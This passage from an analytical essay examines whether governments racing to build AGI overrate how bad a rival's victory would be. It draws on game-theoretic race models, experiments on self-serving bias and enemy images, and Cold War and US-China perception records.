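Suppose a rival's victory would really be 30 percent as bad as catastrophe, but a government puts it at 100 percent. The risk it accepts against a pausing rival rises from about 11 percent to 37.5 percent. If the true risk is 20 percent, it will race when, by its own values, it ought to pause. It needn't be reckless or bad at arithmetic. A mistake about the rival is enough. (Experiments on self-serving judgement suggest why governments might make it.)

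One government's mistake also changes what the other should do. If both put enmity at 0.3 and trusted each other, they could both pause, and each would expect a result worth 0.85. If one instead overstates enmity at 1, it races whatever the other does. The other still judges enmity accurately, but its best reply to a racing rival is to race, and its expected value falls to about 0.72. To an observer, the two governments would now look equally hostile. The first would probably take the second's decision to race as proof that it had been right about its rival.

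Understating enmity is also a mistake. A government that estimated it at 0.3 when the true value was 1 would pass up races that were worth the risk to it. Nothing in the model suggests that either error is more common, and a state that corrected for exaggeration without evidence could make its estimate less accurate.

### What restraint achieves

The worked example assumes that a pause makes the winner safe. Tan (2026) drops this assumption in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In the model, two states are close to deploying AGI, and if one waits, the other deploys with the same chance of catastrophe, so waiting doesn't reduce the risk. The loss from catastrophe lowers the payoffs for going first and going second equally, so it cancels out when a state compares them.

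Suppose AGI costs 1 to deploy, is safe 85 percent of the time, and makes each state lose 100 if it fails. If the winner takes everything, going first beats going second once the prize is worth about 1.2. But a state can expect to gain from deploying, given the risk of catastrophe, only if the prize is worth more than about 18.8. Tan calls the range between these figures the "suicide region", where states deploy although they expect to lose by it. Raising the loss from catastrophe from 100 to 1,000 moves the upper figure to about 178 and leaves the lower one unchanged, so in this model a worse catastrophe enlarges the region without deterring anyone.

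In Tan's equations, the loser of a safe race gets zero or a small share of the prize, while catastrophe brings it an enormous loss. Enmity is therefore always below 1, although Tan writes that states will choose a slim chance of survival by going first over "the certain doom of the follower", which sounds like the premise. Enmity shrinks as catastrophe gets worse, but the states keep racing because restraint gains them nothing.

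This conclusion depends on the assumption that somebody will deploy anyway. Tan contrasts it with *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, in which Abraham, Kavner and Moon studied the decision to enter a race and found that cooperation can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) began with a game in which the United States and China sabotage each other, and found that adding cumulative existential risk could create conditions for cooperation. The size of the catastrophe matters in both models because the players can still avoid it by holding back.

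Tan also describes a motive for racing that needs no hostility. A state that thinks its own AI would be safer than its rival's has a reason to go first for everyone's sake. If a catastrophe is a loss of 100, and the state thinks its own AI is 90 percent safe and its rival's 85 percent, going first is worth an extra 5. That is more than the cost of deployment, so the state would race even if the prize were worth nothing. The same thing happens in the worked example, where a state with no enmity should race if its rival is racing and it thinks its own risk is below 9 percent and the rival's is 15 percent. Both governments can sincerely believe that their own AI is the safer one, but at most one of them is right.

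A treaty can reverse the effect of the premise. In *Part III* of a series on security hardware for AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider two powers that have agreed to limit AI and could use the chips to check on each other. Each power values keeping the treaty at 1, winning a race at 1.5, and both defeat and catastrophe at 0, so enmity is exactly 1. If a race carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, a power gains by breaking the treaty only if its chance of winning would then exceed 74 percent.

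Aarne and Petrie point out that a milder view of defeat, which they think is more realistic, could make cheating on the treaty more tempting. The chance of winning needed to justify cheating falls from 74 to about 61 percent if defeat is worth 0.5, and rises to about 84 percent if defeat is worth −1, in which case the premise is true.

This is the opposite of the worked example because the treaty preserves the balance of power, whereas the pause in that example still leaves each state with an even chance of defeat. Someone who dreads defeat above everything should choose whatever makes it least likely. That means keeping the treaty if it works, but breaking it first if the rival seems about to. The premise therefore strengthens a trusted agreement and weakens a distrusted one, and people who hold it have more reason than anyone to want good inspections.

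*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, makes a further change by assuming that nobody builds superintelligence during a mutual pause. A state that breaks the pause is then certain to build it first, so it only has to decide whether victory is worth the risk of catastrophe. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, the pause is stable once that risk exceeds 10 percent. How bad it would be to lose matters only to a state that fears the other is building in secret, so the post treats verification as the hard part.

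### Limits of the models

Most of these models exclude the premise from the start, including the newest, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). In it, two companies choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses steadily behind or alongside them.

| Model | Value of a rival's safe win | Value of catastrophe | Possible enmity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | 1 − *e* | 0 | 0 to 1 |
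| *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* | 1 − *W*, never below 0 | −*C* | At most 1 |
| Tan | Zero or a share of the prize | −*D*, a large loss | Below 1 |
| Aarne and Petrie | 0 | 0 | Exactly 1 |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Lower but positive profits | No further profits | Below 1 |

The exclusion is reasonable for companies, since a firm that comes second usually still has a business. For states, it is a substantive assumption, and someone who believes the premise can fairly object that the modellers have ruled it out without arguing against it.

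The models disagree about whether secrecy makes a race safer, which a government would want settled. Armstrong and colleagues found that the danger rises when teams know more about each other's capabilities, because teams in a close contest are more tempted to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. In Armstrong's model, the teams choose once, so knowing about the rival only intensifies the competition. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, they can keep adjusting their speed, so a company that sees its rival accelerate can respond before it falls far behind.

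These models also treat each state as a single player who knows what every outcome is worth. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* lists this among its simplifications. Its model treats the harm from uncontrolled AI as an objective quantity, although real governments would have different beliefs about it, and politicians facing an election may not act in their country's long-term interest. The symmetry objection concerns two governments with opposite beliefs about each other, and a model that gives both the correct values from the start cannot represent that dispute.

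A single number for the rival's victory also hides how uncertain it is. Suppose life under the rival has a 90 percent chance of being tolerable, with a value of 0.7, and a 10 percent chance of being horrific, with a value of −5. The average is 0.13, which gives an enmity of 0.87. More than half of that enmity comes from the horrific outcome, which people know least about. Two analysts who agreed about everything else could end up on opposite sides of 1 because they gave that outcome slightly different odds.

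Finally, the payoffs in these models are national preferences, so showing that racing is rational means only that it is rational given what the racer wants. None of the models includes anyone outside the race. Tan compares the race with what a benevolent planner would choose and finds that the planner would wait longer, because she counts the harm of a catastrophe to both competitors. A planner who also counted the people of every other country would wait longer still.

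## Experiments on self-serving judgement and on rivals' motives

A race model takes each government's estimate of its rival as given, even if it is exaggerated. Psychologists can test whether people in a contest judge their rivals more harshly than the facts warrant, though they can't say how bad a Soviet or Chinese victory would really be. Some experimenters give two groups the same evidence but opposite interests. Others describe the same act to everyone and change only which country is named as responsible.

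### One lawsuit, two predictions

Much of the best evidence comes from experiments using an invented lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. Two students read the same 27 pages of testimony, one playing the plaintiff, who wanted $100,000, and the other the defendant. They had half an hour to settle, and each lost $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes they took. If they failed to settle, the plaintiff received whatever a judge had awarded after reading the same file. Before bargaining, each student guessed the judge's award and earned a reward if the guess was close.

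*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that plaintiffs guessed almost twice as much as defendants on average. Participants were assigned their roles at random, so differences in knowledge or character can't explain the gap.

The economist Colin Camerer joined the three of them for *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), which varied when the students learned their roles. Of the pairs who knew their roles before reading the file, 28 percent failed to settle, compared with 6 percent of those who learned them afterwards. Both groups had the same interest in winning once the bargaining began, so the difference must have arisen while they read. Hippel and Hoeppner's *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory, with largely the same results. American and Chinese officials are all in the first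 group's position, because they knew which country was theirs before they studied the rivalry.

The bias also seems to cause the failures to settle. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff repeated the lawsuit experiment with 98 business students, and asked about half of them to list the weaknesses in their own case after reading the file. Nine of the 26 ordinary pairs failed to settle, compared with one of the 23 pairs who made lists. The gap between the two sides' guesses of the judge's award was about $21,800 in the ordinary pairs, more than two thirds of the actual award, and about $4,700 in the pairs who made lists. The sample is small, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the effect is very large.

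In earlier work, Babcock and colleagues had simply warned participants about the bias, which changed neither their guesses nor how often they settled. The participants expected their opponents to show the bias but seemed to think they were immune themselves. In 2002, the psychologists Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross named this pattern the "bias blind spot", after asking people how prone they and others were to a list of known biases. An American official who reads about these experiments is therefore likely to see the bias in Beijing's thinking rather than their own.

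Being assigned a side can bias even law students, who train to argue either side. In *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) studied 391 law students who held mock Supreme Court arguments about an insider-trading case. Each student was randomly assigned to represent the government, represent the accused trader or act as a justice. Afterwards, more than half of the government's lawyers predicted that the government would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of the trader's lawyers, with the justices in between. Most of the students had known their roles for 40 minutes or less. Spamann reminded some of them that he now wanted the opinion of a "neutral, sober observer", but they were just as biased as the rest.

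Nobody knew the right answer in this case, because the Supreme Court had declined to hear it. Spamann could still detect bias because the true chance of a government victory was a single number and the two groups gave systematically different estimates, so at least one group had to be wrong. But he adds that the difference alone is not enough to tell which. Perhaps only one side's lawyers were biased, or both were biased in the same direction, one more than the other. Likewise, even perfect evidence that nationality shapes people's estimates in Washington and Beijing would not rule out that one country's estimate is about right.

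Spamann also avoids the term "self-serving bias". He notes that people keep their slanted view after they have given up the role and no longer have a motive for the view, which suggests that the mind fits the evidence into a coherent story and then keeps it. This matters for the convenience objection because, if Spamann is right, an official with nothing to gain from a race could still overrate his own side's case from having spent years arguing it.

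Some experiments come closer to testing the convenience objection by asking whether people think badly of others to excuse their own unfairness. In a game devised by Rafael Di Tella and colleagues (2015), one player divided 20 tokens with a second player, who could take a bribe in return for making the tokens worth less. Players who could keep more tokens for themselves were more likely to believe that the others were corrupt. Verrina (2025), in *Upset but (almost) correct*, ran a close variant with a larger sample and did not find this effect. If anything, the players' beliefs leaned the other way. A token game between strangers is very different from an arms race, so this result doesn't refute the convenience objection. But the experimental evidence that people overrate their own case is much stronger than the evidence that they think badly of a rival to justify attacking him.

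### The same act by friend and enemy

Unlike rivals, the students in the lawsuit had no history with each other. In a 1954 study, Albert Hastorf and Hadley Cantril showed Princeton and Dartmouth students a rough football game between their universities and asked them to count the fouls. Each team's supporters counted fewer fouls by that team than the other side's supporters did.

In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stuart Oskamp found that American students approved of acts by the United States and disapproved of similar or identical acts by the Soviet Union. Oskamp and Hartry (1968), in *A factor-analytic study of the double standard in attitudes*, asked 320 first-year students to rate 50 actions that both countries had recently taken. The students almost always rated the American version favourably and usually rated the Soviet version unfavourably. Gregory Sande and colleagues (1989) found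 that students also credited the United States with better motives than the Soviet Union when both did the same thing.

*U.S. and Canadian Attitudes Toward International Interactions* (1992) reports a replication of this result with American and French-Canadian students, using some of Oskamp's original statements. Both groups showed the double standard, and the Americans showed it more strongly. Canada was an American ally and within range of Soviet missiles, so the difference may come from the Americans belonging to one of the two rival countries. It may equally come from what Quebec newspapers printed.

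These studies have a weakness that the lawsuit experiment lacks. Readers could draw on what they knew about the Soviet Union when judging its actions, whereas students could infer nothing from the word "plaintiff" about who had caused the accident. By the time Oskamp gave out his questionnaires, the Soviet army had crushed an uprising in Hungary. Someone who knew this could reasonably find a Soviet troop movement more alarming than an American one, even if the questionnaire described them identically. A double standard may therefore be prejudice, sound inference from a country's record, or some of each, and the ratings alone can't separate them.

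When Oskamp and Hartry gave students a two-sided presentation of the facts, the students' attitudes became more neutral, and in particular they thought less well of warlike acts by their own country. This suggests that part of the double standard came from hearing one side's account, and that students could revise it. The double standard was also largest for warlike and competitive acts, fairly small for conciliatory ones, and almost absent for the free exchange of information. This pattern doesn't fit the strongest version of the enemy-image objection, in which people treat every friendly gesture by the enemy as a trick.

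People do, however, value an offer less when it comes from an enemy, which psychologists call reactive devaluation. In *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002) took a peace plan that the Israeli government had written and told some Israeli Jews that it came from the Palestinians. Those readers liked it less than readers who knew its real source. In a second study, Jewish and Arab citizens of Israel both rated a Palestinian plan lower when they thought the other side had written it. When Maoz and colleagues attributed a proposal to Israel's dovish government, Arabs and Jewish hawks thought it bad for their own people, while Jewish doves did not.

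Some suspicion is reasonable here too. A buyer who can't judge a used car learns something from the seller's eagerness to sell. But the readers in the first study were evaluating their own government's terms, and the false label led them to reject something their own negotiators had wanted. A government that made this mistake with an offer to limit AI would conclude that it must either race or surrender, when it could also have agreed to the limits.

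Governments can also use this habit. Wang and Hsu describe how Chinese state media drew on the public's existing hostility to the United States when Russia invaded Ukraine. Xinhua, the state news agency, published six consecutive commentaries accusing Washington of being the true instigator. Readers who already see a country as an enemy may blame it even for what a third country does.

### Whose hatred, and whose love

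The premise depends heavily on the rival's motive. A rival who fights from hatred might use a permanent victory to torment the defeated. One who fights mainly to protect his own people has less reason to go on hurting anyone once he is safe, though many conquerors have loved their own people and murdered others.

*Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict* (Waytz, Young and Ginges, 2014) examined how people explain each side's part in a conflict. In the first of its five studies, 285 American Democrats and Republicans rated the motives of one party on a scale from 1 to 7. Those rating their own party gave it 4.5 for love of its own members and 3.6 for hatred of its opponents. Those rating the opposing party nearly reversed these scores, giving it 3.5 for love and 4.6 for hatred.

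In the next two studies, the researchers asked the question about a violent conflict. They surveyed representative samples of 497 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians, asking why many Israelis supported bombing Gaza and why many Palestinians supported firing rockets from it. Respondents rated motives from 1 (certainly not this motive) to 4 (certainly this motive).

| Motive | Israelis' rating | Palestinians' rating |
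|---|---|---|
| Israelis' love of Israel | 3.10 | 2.77 |
| Israelis' hatred of Palestinians | 2.30 | 3.45 |
| Palestinians' love of Palestine | 2.23 | 3.34 |
| Palestinians' hatred of Israelis | 3.27 | 3.29 |

Each side attributed more love than hatred to itself and more hatred than love to its enemy. Surprisingly, the last row shows that Israelis rated Palestinian hatred almost exactly as Palestinians themselves did, but underestimated Palestinian love. If the Israelis described themselves honestly, the Palestinians misjudged both Israeli love and Israeli hatred, and were further off about hatred.

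That condition matters because people may flatter themselves. If Israelis understated their own hatred, the Palestinians' rating of it could be closer to the truth than their own. Waytz and colleagues use "bias" to mean a tendency to answer in a certain way, not an error. But they also cite research in which aggression between groups stems at least as much from love of one's own side as from hatred of the other, which would make the usual view of enemies mistaken on average.

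Hatred is sometimes real, however. Weisel and Böhm, in *“Ingroup love” and “outgroup hate” in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, had football fans and party supporters play games in which they could keep their money, spend it to help their own group, or spend it at the other group's expense. They varied how bitter the rivalry was by changing which group the players faced. Earlier research had found that love of one's own group was the main motive, but in these games hatred could also be important, depending on how strong the enmity was and whether the quarrel was about morality. Players were more willing to deny a hated group a benefit than to actively harm it. The Cold War was a bitter quarrel about morality, and so is much of the argument over China, so a rival's hatred may be real in such cases.

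Hughes and Stewart (2025), in *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias*, replicated the main finding with two samples of American party supporters, of 635 and 641 people. They wrote that nobody had replicated it before. After setting other factors aside, the effect accounted for about 26 percent of the variation in answers in both samples, compared with 23 percent in the original American study. It accounted for 32 percent among the 500 people whom they questioned again three months later. Hughes and Stewart had not registered their plans in advance, which leaves researchers more freedom to choose a favourable analysis, but the results are large and consistent.

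They also asked participants how threatened they felt by the other party. Those who felt more threatened thought worse of the other party's motives, but their view of their own party's motives was no different. The researchers measured the feeling of threat rather than creating it, so they can't tell which came first. Feeling threatened may make people think worse of the other party's motives, or people who believe the other party hates them may reasonably feel threatened.

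Seeing an enemy as hateful is only weakly related to refusing to deal with him. In the fourth study by Waytz and colleagues, 498 Israelis explained Palestinian violence and then answered questions about peace. Those who saw more hatred than love behind the violence were less willing to negotiate and less likely to say they would vote for a peace deal. But the correlation with willingness to negotiate was −0.23, so perceived motive accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in willingness, and for about 2 percent of the variation in voting intention. *Ingroup biases and the US-Soviet conflict*, an American dissertation from the Cold War, likewise reports that adults who interpreted Soviet actions less favourably gave more support to missile defence and higher military spending. Neither result shows that the belief produced the policy preference, since someone who already wants missile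 defence has a reason to think badly of Moscow.

### Why hawks may have an advantage

In *Why Hawks Win*, Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who won the Nobel prize in economics, and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon argued that policymakers come to a debate predisposed to believe their hawkish advisers. They had listed the biases that psychologists had found over forty years, and reported that every one favoured the hawks. They therefore thought that errors in judging enemies don't cancel out across a government, as they might if people erred in both directions equally often.

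One of these is a false sense of transparency. People who mean no harm assume that others can see this, so they do too little to reassure them. The other side, which may be just as peaceful, sees more hostility than there is and responds with hostility of its own. Kahneman and Renshon's later paper *Hawkish Biases*, in passages reprinted by Econlib (2015), describes the result as a cycle of escalation between two parties who both started with good intentions.

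Another bias is optimism. Renshon told Harvard Magazine that leaders exaggerate their strengths, overestimate how much they control, and are too hopeful about outcomes. He and Kahneman described the prediction that the Iraq war would be a "cakewalk" as the latest in a long string of bad hawkish forecasts.

The prospect of a loss also changes how much risk people will accept. Offered a choice between losing $890 for certain and a 90 percent chance of losing $1,000, most people gamble, although the gamble loses $900 on average. A government that expects to lose a race is in a similar position. It may accept a terrible risk because the alternative feels like a sure loss, without having judged that defeat would be worse than extinction. Officials could then be making that claim only afterwards, to explain the decision.

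These biases affect different parts of the decision. A hostile picture of the rival raises the estimate of how bad defeat would be, while optimism makes the gamble look safer and more likely to succeed. Suppose defeat would really be 0.8 times as bad as extinction, and racing adds ten percentage points to the chance of extinction while taking eight off the chance of defeat. Racing would be worthwhile only if defeat were more than 1.25 times as bad as extinction (ten divided by eight), so the government should stay out. Now suppose the government judges defeat to be as bad as extinction, and estimates the added danger at eight points and the benefit at ten. The threshold falls to 0.8 and racing looks clearly worthwhile, though no single estimate was off by more than a quarter.

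Kahneman and Renshon's argument is weaker than their list of biases makes it look. The number of biases doesn't measure their strength, and some can favour either hawks or doves. Optimism, for example, encourages war when it is about one's own army and appeasement when it is about a dictator's promises. Kahneman and Renshon granted that hawks are sometimes right, and gave the British debates before the Second World War as an example.

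Governments also decide in groups, where colleagues might catch each other's mistakes. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) tested this in three large experiments. The experiments covered the tendency to gamble when facing losses, the habit of assuming that a rival's harmful acts are deliberate, and reactive devaluation. The researchers varied how the groups worked, but none of the variations reduced the biases. "Groups don't seem to make significantly better decisions than individuals do," Joshua Kertzer told the Harvard Gazette in 2022, adding that people's appetite for risk when facing losses may even grow when they decide together. Vitoria's advice that a prince should consult many people before going to war may therefore help only if some of them start with different views.

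### What changes when people learn the truth

Some beliefs about opponents are easy to check by asking the opponents. Samantha Moore-Berg and colleagues (2020) asked American Democrats and Republicans how much they disliked and dehumanised each other, and how much they thought the other party disliked and dehumanised them. Both parties guessed about twice the true level. Jeffrey Lees and Mina Cikara (2020) found that partisans similarly exaggerated how the other side would react to something the partisans' own party had done, such as redrawing electoral districts. Partisans who were told the real answers became less inclined to think that the other party was obstructing them on purpose. A replication led by Kai Ruggeri (2021), with more than 10,000 people in 26 countries, found the exaggeration in most places, and giving people the facts again reduced it.

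The effects of such corrections may last for a while after the experiment. Joseph Mernyk and colleagues (2022) told Americans how few of their opponents really supported political violence. The participants' own support for violence fell, and it was still lower about a month later.

Waytz and colleagues corrected people's views of their opponents without giving them any information. In their fifth study, 331 Democrats and Republicans rated the other party's motives, and the researchers promised half of them money for accurate answers. The unpaid half gave the other party 5.3 for hatred and 3.9 for love, while the paid half gave it 4.4 for hatred and 4.7 for love, so a small reward reversed the usual pattern. People may therefore overstate the hatred they see in opponents when accuracy earns them nothing. The lawsuit students, by contrast, were biased even though accurate guesses earned them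 a reward.

The paid partisans also became slightly more optimistic about reaching agreement, from 3.1 to 3.5. They did not become significantly more willing to negotiate.

Correcting false beliefs about history achieved even less in *Fighting the Past*, a preregistered experiment in which Jewish Israelis read arguments that wrongly denied any Jewish responsibility for the Palestinian exodus during the creation of Israel. Those who had just recalled a time when they lacked control were more likely to believe these arguments. Accurate information reduced the false beliefs whether or not people felt in control, but it did not change their attitudes toward Palestinians or their support for the peace process. *Fighting the Past* suggests that such beliefs may be more a symptom of the conflict than a reason it persists.

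Mistaken beliefs about a rival's motives are also harder to correct between states. Pollsters can ask a representative sample of Republicans what they think of Democrats, but they can't survey the leadership in Beijing. Even if a survey showed that ordinary Chinese people were friendly, that would be little evidence of what their government would do with permanent power over the world.

### From students to governments

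Most of the people in these experiments were students or party supporters answering questions that had little effect on their lives. The results may not apply to officials, who have more knowledge, better information and colleagues whose job is to find mistakes. Babcock and colleagues expected this objection and cite evidence against it. The wording of a choice sways professional negotiators and doctors as well as students, and the Pennsylvania school negotiators who seemed to judge in their own favour were also experienced. Practising lawyers overrate the cases they are working on, though Spamann notes that lawyers partly choose their side and may have chosen it because they believed in it. The same is true of officials, since people who fear China have more reason than others to seek a job in defence.

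Experience corrects a bias only if people discover they were wrong and blame their own judgement. Babcock and colleagues doubted that even lawyers learn this way, since they can blame a bad result on an unfair judge. A government that estimates how terrible a rival's permanent victory would be can't find out whether it was right unless the rival wins.

The larger gap is that none of these researchers asked about the premise that a rival's victory is worse than extinction. They measured guesses about an award, approval of foreign policy, the motives of party supporters and reactions to a peace plan. Given these results, it is reasonable to expect that people overestimate how bad a rival's rule would be, but we can't work out by how much. Whether the error matters depends on its size and on how bad the rival's rule would really be. On a scale where extinction is 1, a true figure of 0.1 is still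 far below 1 when doubled. Doubling a true figure of 0.6 makes a false premise seem true. If the true figure is 3, the premise holds even after a large exaggeration has been corrected.

An experiment to test the premise itself would be easy to design. Researchers could describe life under a permanent world government in detail, including its prisons, its surveillance, what people may read and how long they live, and ask American and Chinese participants whether human extinction would be better. Half of each group would read that Washington runs this government and half that Beijing does. Because the description would specify most of what participants usually infer from a country's name, it would be hard to attribute a large difference in their answers to the countries' records.

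## Surveys, texts and archives: how rivals saw each other

Few of the people in these experiments had any say over weapons, so the record of what real rivals thought is closer to the case that matters. It bears on two questions that people often confuse: whether each rival suspected the other of the same thing, and whether those suspicions were accurate. Even when both sides hold the same suspicion, one of them may be right.

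### What Americans and Russians said about each other

In the summer of 1960, soon after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, the Cornell psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner travelled around the Soviet Union talking to people. He was born in Moscow and spoke Russian. People who approach a foreigner may not be typical, so he often picked a seat before entering a public place and talked to whoever was sitting nearby.

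In *The Mirror Image in Soviet-American Relations* (1961), Bronfenbrenner grouped what he heard from Soviet citizens under five themes: the Americans were the aggressors, their government exploited and deceived its people, most of those people did not really support it, Americans could not be trusted, and their policy verged on madness. He recognised all five, because Americans said the same things about the Soviet Union.

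This is weak evidence of how common the beliefs were, because he worked alone, relied on his own sense of what Americans thought, and spoke to people who had reason to be careful with a foreigner. The Soviet government had also worked hard to produce these beliefs. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Side of the Cultural Cold War* describes a postwar ideological campaign, promoted by Stalin himself, that turned the United States from an ally into "enemy number one" almost overnight. Soviet citizens may have been as sincere as Americans, but they had less chance to check their beliefs.

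Bronfenbrenner kept going back, and Time magazine later counted nine visits since 1960. *Young Trees* (1983) reprints his story of a class of American schoolchildren discussing why the Russians had trees along their roads. One child thought the trees stopped people from seeing what was going on beyond the road, and another thought planting them made work for prisoners. When he asked why American roads had trees, the children said they gave shade and kept the dust down.

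Both sides usually blamed the other's rulers, not its people. A report published by the U.S. State Department, based on an American observer's fifteen months of daily contact with Soviet citizens, found that people of all backgrounds distinguished ordinary Americans from the American "system" of government, big business and the arms industry. Americans often described Russians as victims of their own government. This distinction is a problem for the view that a rival's victory would be worse than extinction, because if the people on the other side are decent and oppressed, there is reason not to risk killing them as well as reason to want them free.

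The most systematic comparison comes from a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research. Frei (1986), in *Perceived Images*, applied the same checklist of topics to about five years of official Soviet and American statements. He also interviewed officials in both capitals and reviewed Western academic writing on the Soviet Union. Many of the accusations he found were nearly identical:

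| Topic | Soviet view of the United States | American view of the Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Aims | Destroying communism and gaining military superiority | World domination |
| Honesty | Predictably unreliable | Lies and exploits deception |
| Nuclear plans | A surprise attack, unless Soviet strength prevents it | Destroying American weapons first in a crisis |
| Arms talks | A way to gain superiority and calm opinion at home | A way to lull and divide the West |
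| Reason for signing treaties | The growing strength of socialism forces it to | American pressure forces it to |

The two sides also had real differences. Soviet officials saw world politics as a struggle between classes, while American officials saw a world of sovereign nations. The Americans cared much more about verifying treaties, and the Soviets regarded verification as a pretext for spying.

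Frei chose texts that reflected the views of the top leadership, not a statistical sample, and he warned that governments cooperate more in practice than their statements suggest. Some of what officials publish may only be what they want others to believe. But his study shows that the two governments publicly accused each other of much the same things. In his summary of their positions, each side often expresses fear that the other wants to dominate the world, but neither claims that extinction would be better.

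### Nuclear war or communist rule

Pollsters came closer to asking whether a rival's victory is worse than extinction. During the Berlin crisis, Time reported on a British Gallup poll with the question "Would you rather be Red than dead?" Thirty-one percent chose Red, 21 percent preferred nuclear war to communist rule, and 48 percent refused to answer. In a US poll during the 1961 crisis, 82 percent preferred nuclear war to communism, according to *Better Dead Than Red*, an online exhibit about civil defence.

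The refusals can't account for the gap, because even if every British person who refused had preferred war, the total would have been 69 percent. The wording might account for some of it. The British question used a slogan, which *Time* called loaded, and the exhibit doesn't give the American question or name the pollster. Britain was also smaller than the United States and much closer to the Soviet Union.

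Neither poll asked about human extinction. An American who chose nuclear war may have expected to survive it, or at least expected the country to. In Britain, only 3 percent thought they had a good chance of living through an all-out nuclear war, so those who chose war there were probably closer to accepting their own deaths. But people can be willing to die and still think the human race should go on. The polls are good evidence that many Americans said they would accept a terrible war to avoid communist rule, but not that people had compared communist rule with the end of humanity.

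Nobody could run a comparable poll in the Soviet Union, so the evidence for the Soviet side has to come from what leaders said. In March 1954, the Soviet prime minister, Georgy Malenkov, said that another world war would mean the end of world civilization. His colleagues objected, and he soon returned to the official position that such a war would destroy capitalism. That position assumed that socialism would survive and win, so it is not a Soviet version of "better dead than Red".

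The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is a clearer case. Fidel Castro wrote to Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, urging him to use nuclear weapons against the United States if the Americans invaded Cuba. Khrushchev refused, replying that the Soviet Union was not struggling against imperialism in order to die. Castro answered that Cubans had known a nuclear war would annihilate them. So Castro accepted something like the national version of the premise, that it is better for one's country to perish than to submit, while Khrushchev, who had the weapons, rejected it.

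### The United States and China

Americans and Chinese people now have poor opinions of each other's countries. In a Pew Research Center survey in early 2025, 77 percent of American adults viewed China unfavourably and 33 percent called it an enemy, though both figures had fallen since the previous year. In Tsinghua University surveys in 2024 and 2025, Chinese respondents rated the United States below the midpoint of a five-point scale on average. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, and some Chinese respondents may not have felt free to answer honestly. Disliking a country is also a much milder attitude than preferring extinction to its victory.

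Chinese leaders express fear of American dominance. In March 2023, Xi Jinping accused Western countries led by the United States of "containment, encirclement and suppression". A Foreign Ministry report from the month before, *US Hegemony and Its Perils*, said that Washington uses its technological power to hold back other countries. China's Global AI Governance Initiative, published in October 2023, opposed technological monopolies and exclusive blocs in AI. It also called for AI to remain under human control, but it didn't rank the two dangers.

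Some Chinese scientists have treated loss of control over AI as a threat to both countries. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin joined Western colleagues to warn of catastrophic or even existential risks from AI and call for international cooperation. However, they are not strategists and don't decide what risks the government takes.

The Chinese statements closest to the premise are much older. In Moscow in 1957, Mao Zedong said that if half of humanity died in a nuclear war, the other half would remain, imperialism would be gone, and the whole world would become socialist. Two years earlier he had told the Finnish ambassador that even if American bombs blew up the earth, it would hardly matter to the universe. China had no nuclear weapons, so Mao was probably trying to show that the United States couldn't intimidate him. His remarks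 show a shocking indifference to mass death, but in 1957 he assumed that half of humanity would survive, and in 1955 he was not comparing extinction with American rule.

None of this shows that present Chinese leaders or strategists think an American victory would be worse than extinction, so that half of the symmetry is an assumption. The public record doesn't show that they reject that view either, since a government would be unlikely to announce that it was willing to risk everyone's lives. The symmetry objection still stands, because it requires only that each side could sincerely hold the belief. But it would be wrong to say that both governments in the race are known to prefer extinction to defeat.

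### How hostile beliefs survive friendly acts

In 1962, the political scientist Ole Holsti published a study of several hundred public statements by John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state from 1953 to 1959. Holsti scored how hostile Dulles considered Soviet policy at different times, how strong and successful he considered the Soviet Union, and how good or bad he considered it in general. When Dulles saw Soviet policy as less hostile, he also tended to see the country as weaker and less successful, but he did not think any better of it.

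In 1956, for example, the Soviet Union announced that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men. Dulles attributed the cut to economic need and said he would rather have the men standing guard than making atomic bombs. On this reasoning, a smaller Soviet army was a threat because it freed men to build weapons, though a larger one would have been a threat too. Holsti called this an "inherent bad faith" model, in which nothing the rival does can count as evidence of good intentions.

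Holsti's study covers one man's public statements, and Dulles had reasons to sound tough in public. Dulles may also have been partly right, because Khrushchev did want to save money. But a government can disarm because it is short of money and still want peace, so Dulles's mistake, if he made one, was to treat evidence of weakness as ruling out good faith.

Frei found the same habit on both sides a generation later. Soviet officials thought Soviet resistance, not peaceful intentions, had kept the United States from attacking while it still had nuclear superiority. American officials assumed that Moscow would seize any opportunity unless someone stopped it, so when it held back, they credited American firmness. Each government complained that the other ignored its goodwill gestures, yet interpreted the other's gestures as signs of weakness or proof that toughness worked.

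Someone who takes both restraint and aggression as confirmation that a rival is dangerous can't use the rival's behaviour to test that belief. Even decades of such confirmation provide very little evidence about the rival's intentions.

Actual weapons can have a similar effect, as Robert Jervis explained in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). Suppose two states both want only to be safe. The first builds missiles to defend itself. The second can't be sure what they are for, so it builds some too. The first assumes the second knows that the original missiles are defensive, so it can't see why a peaceful country would respond with missiles. It concludes that the second must be planning an attack and builds more. The second state reasons the same way. Jervis called this a spiral. Much of what each side takes as evidence of the other's hostility is a response to its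 own actions.

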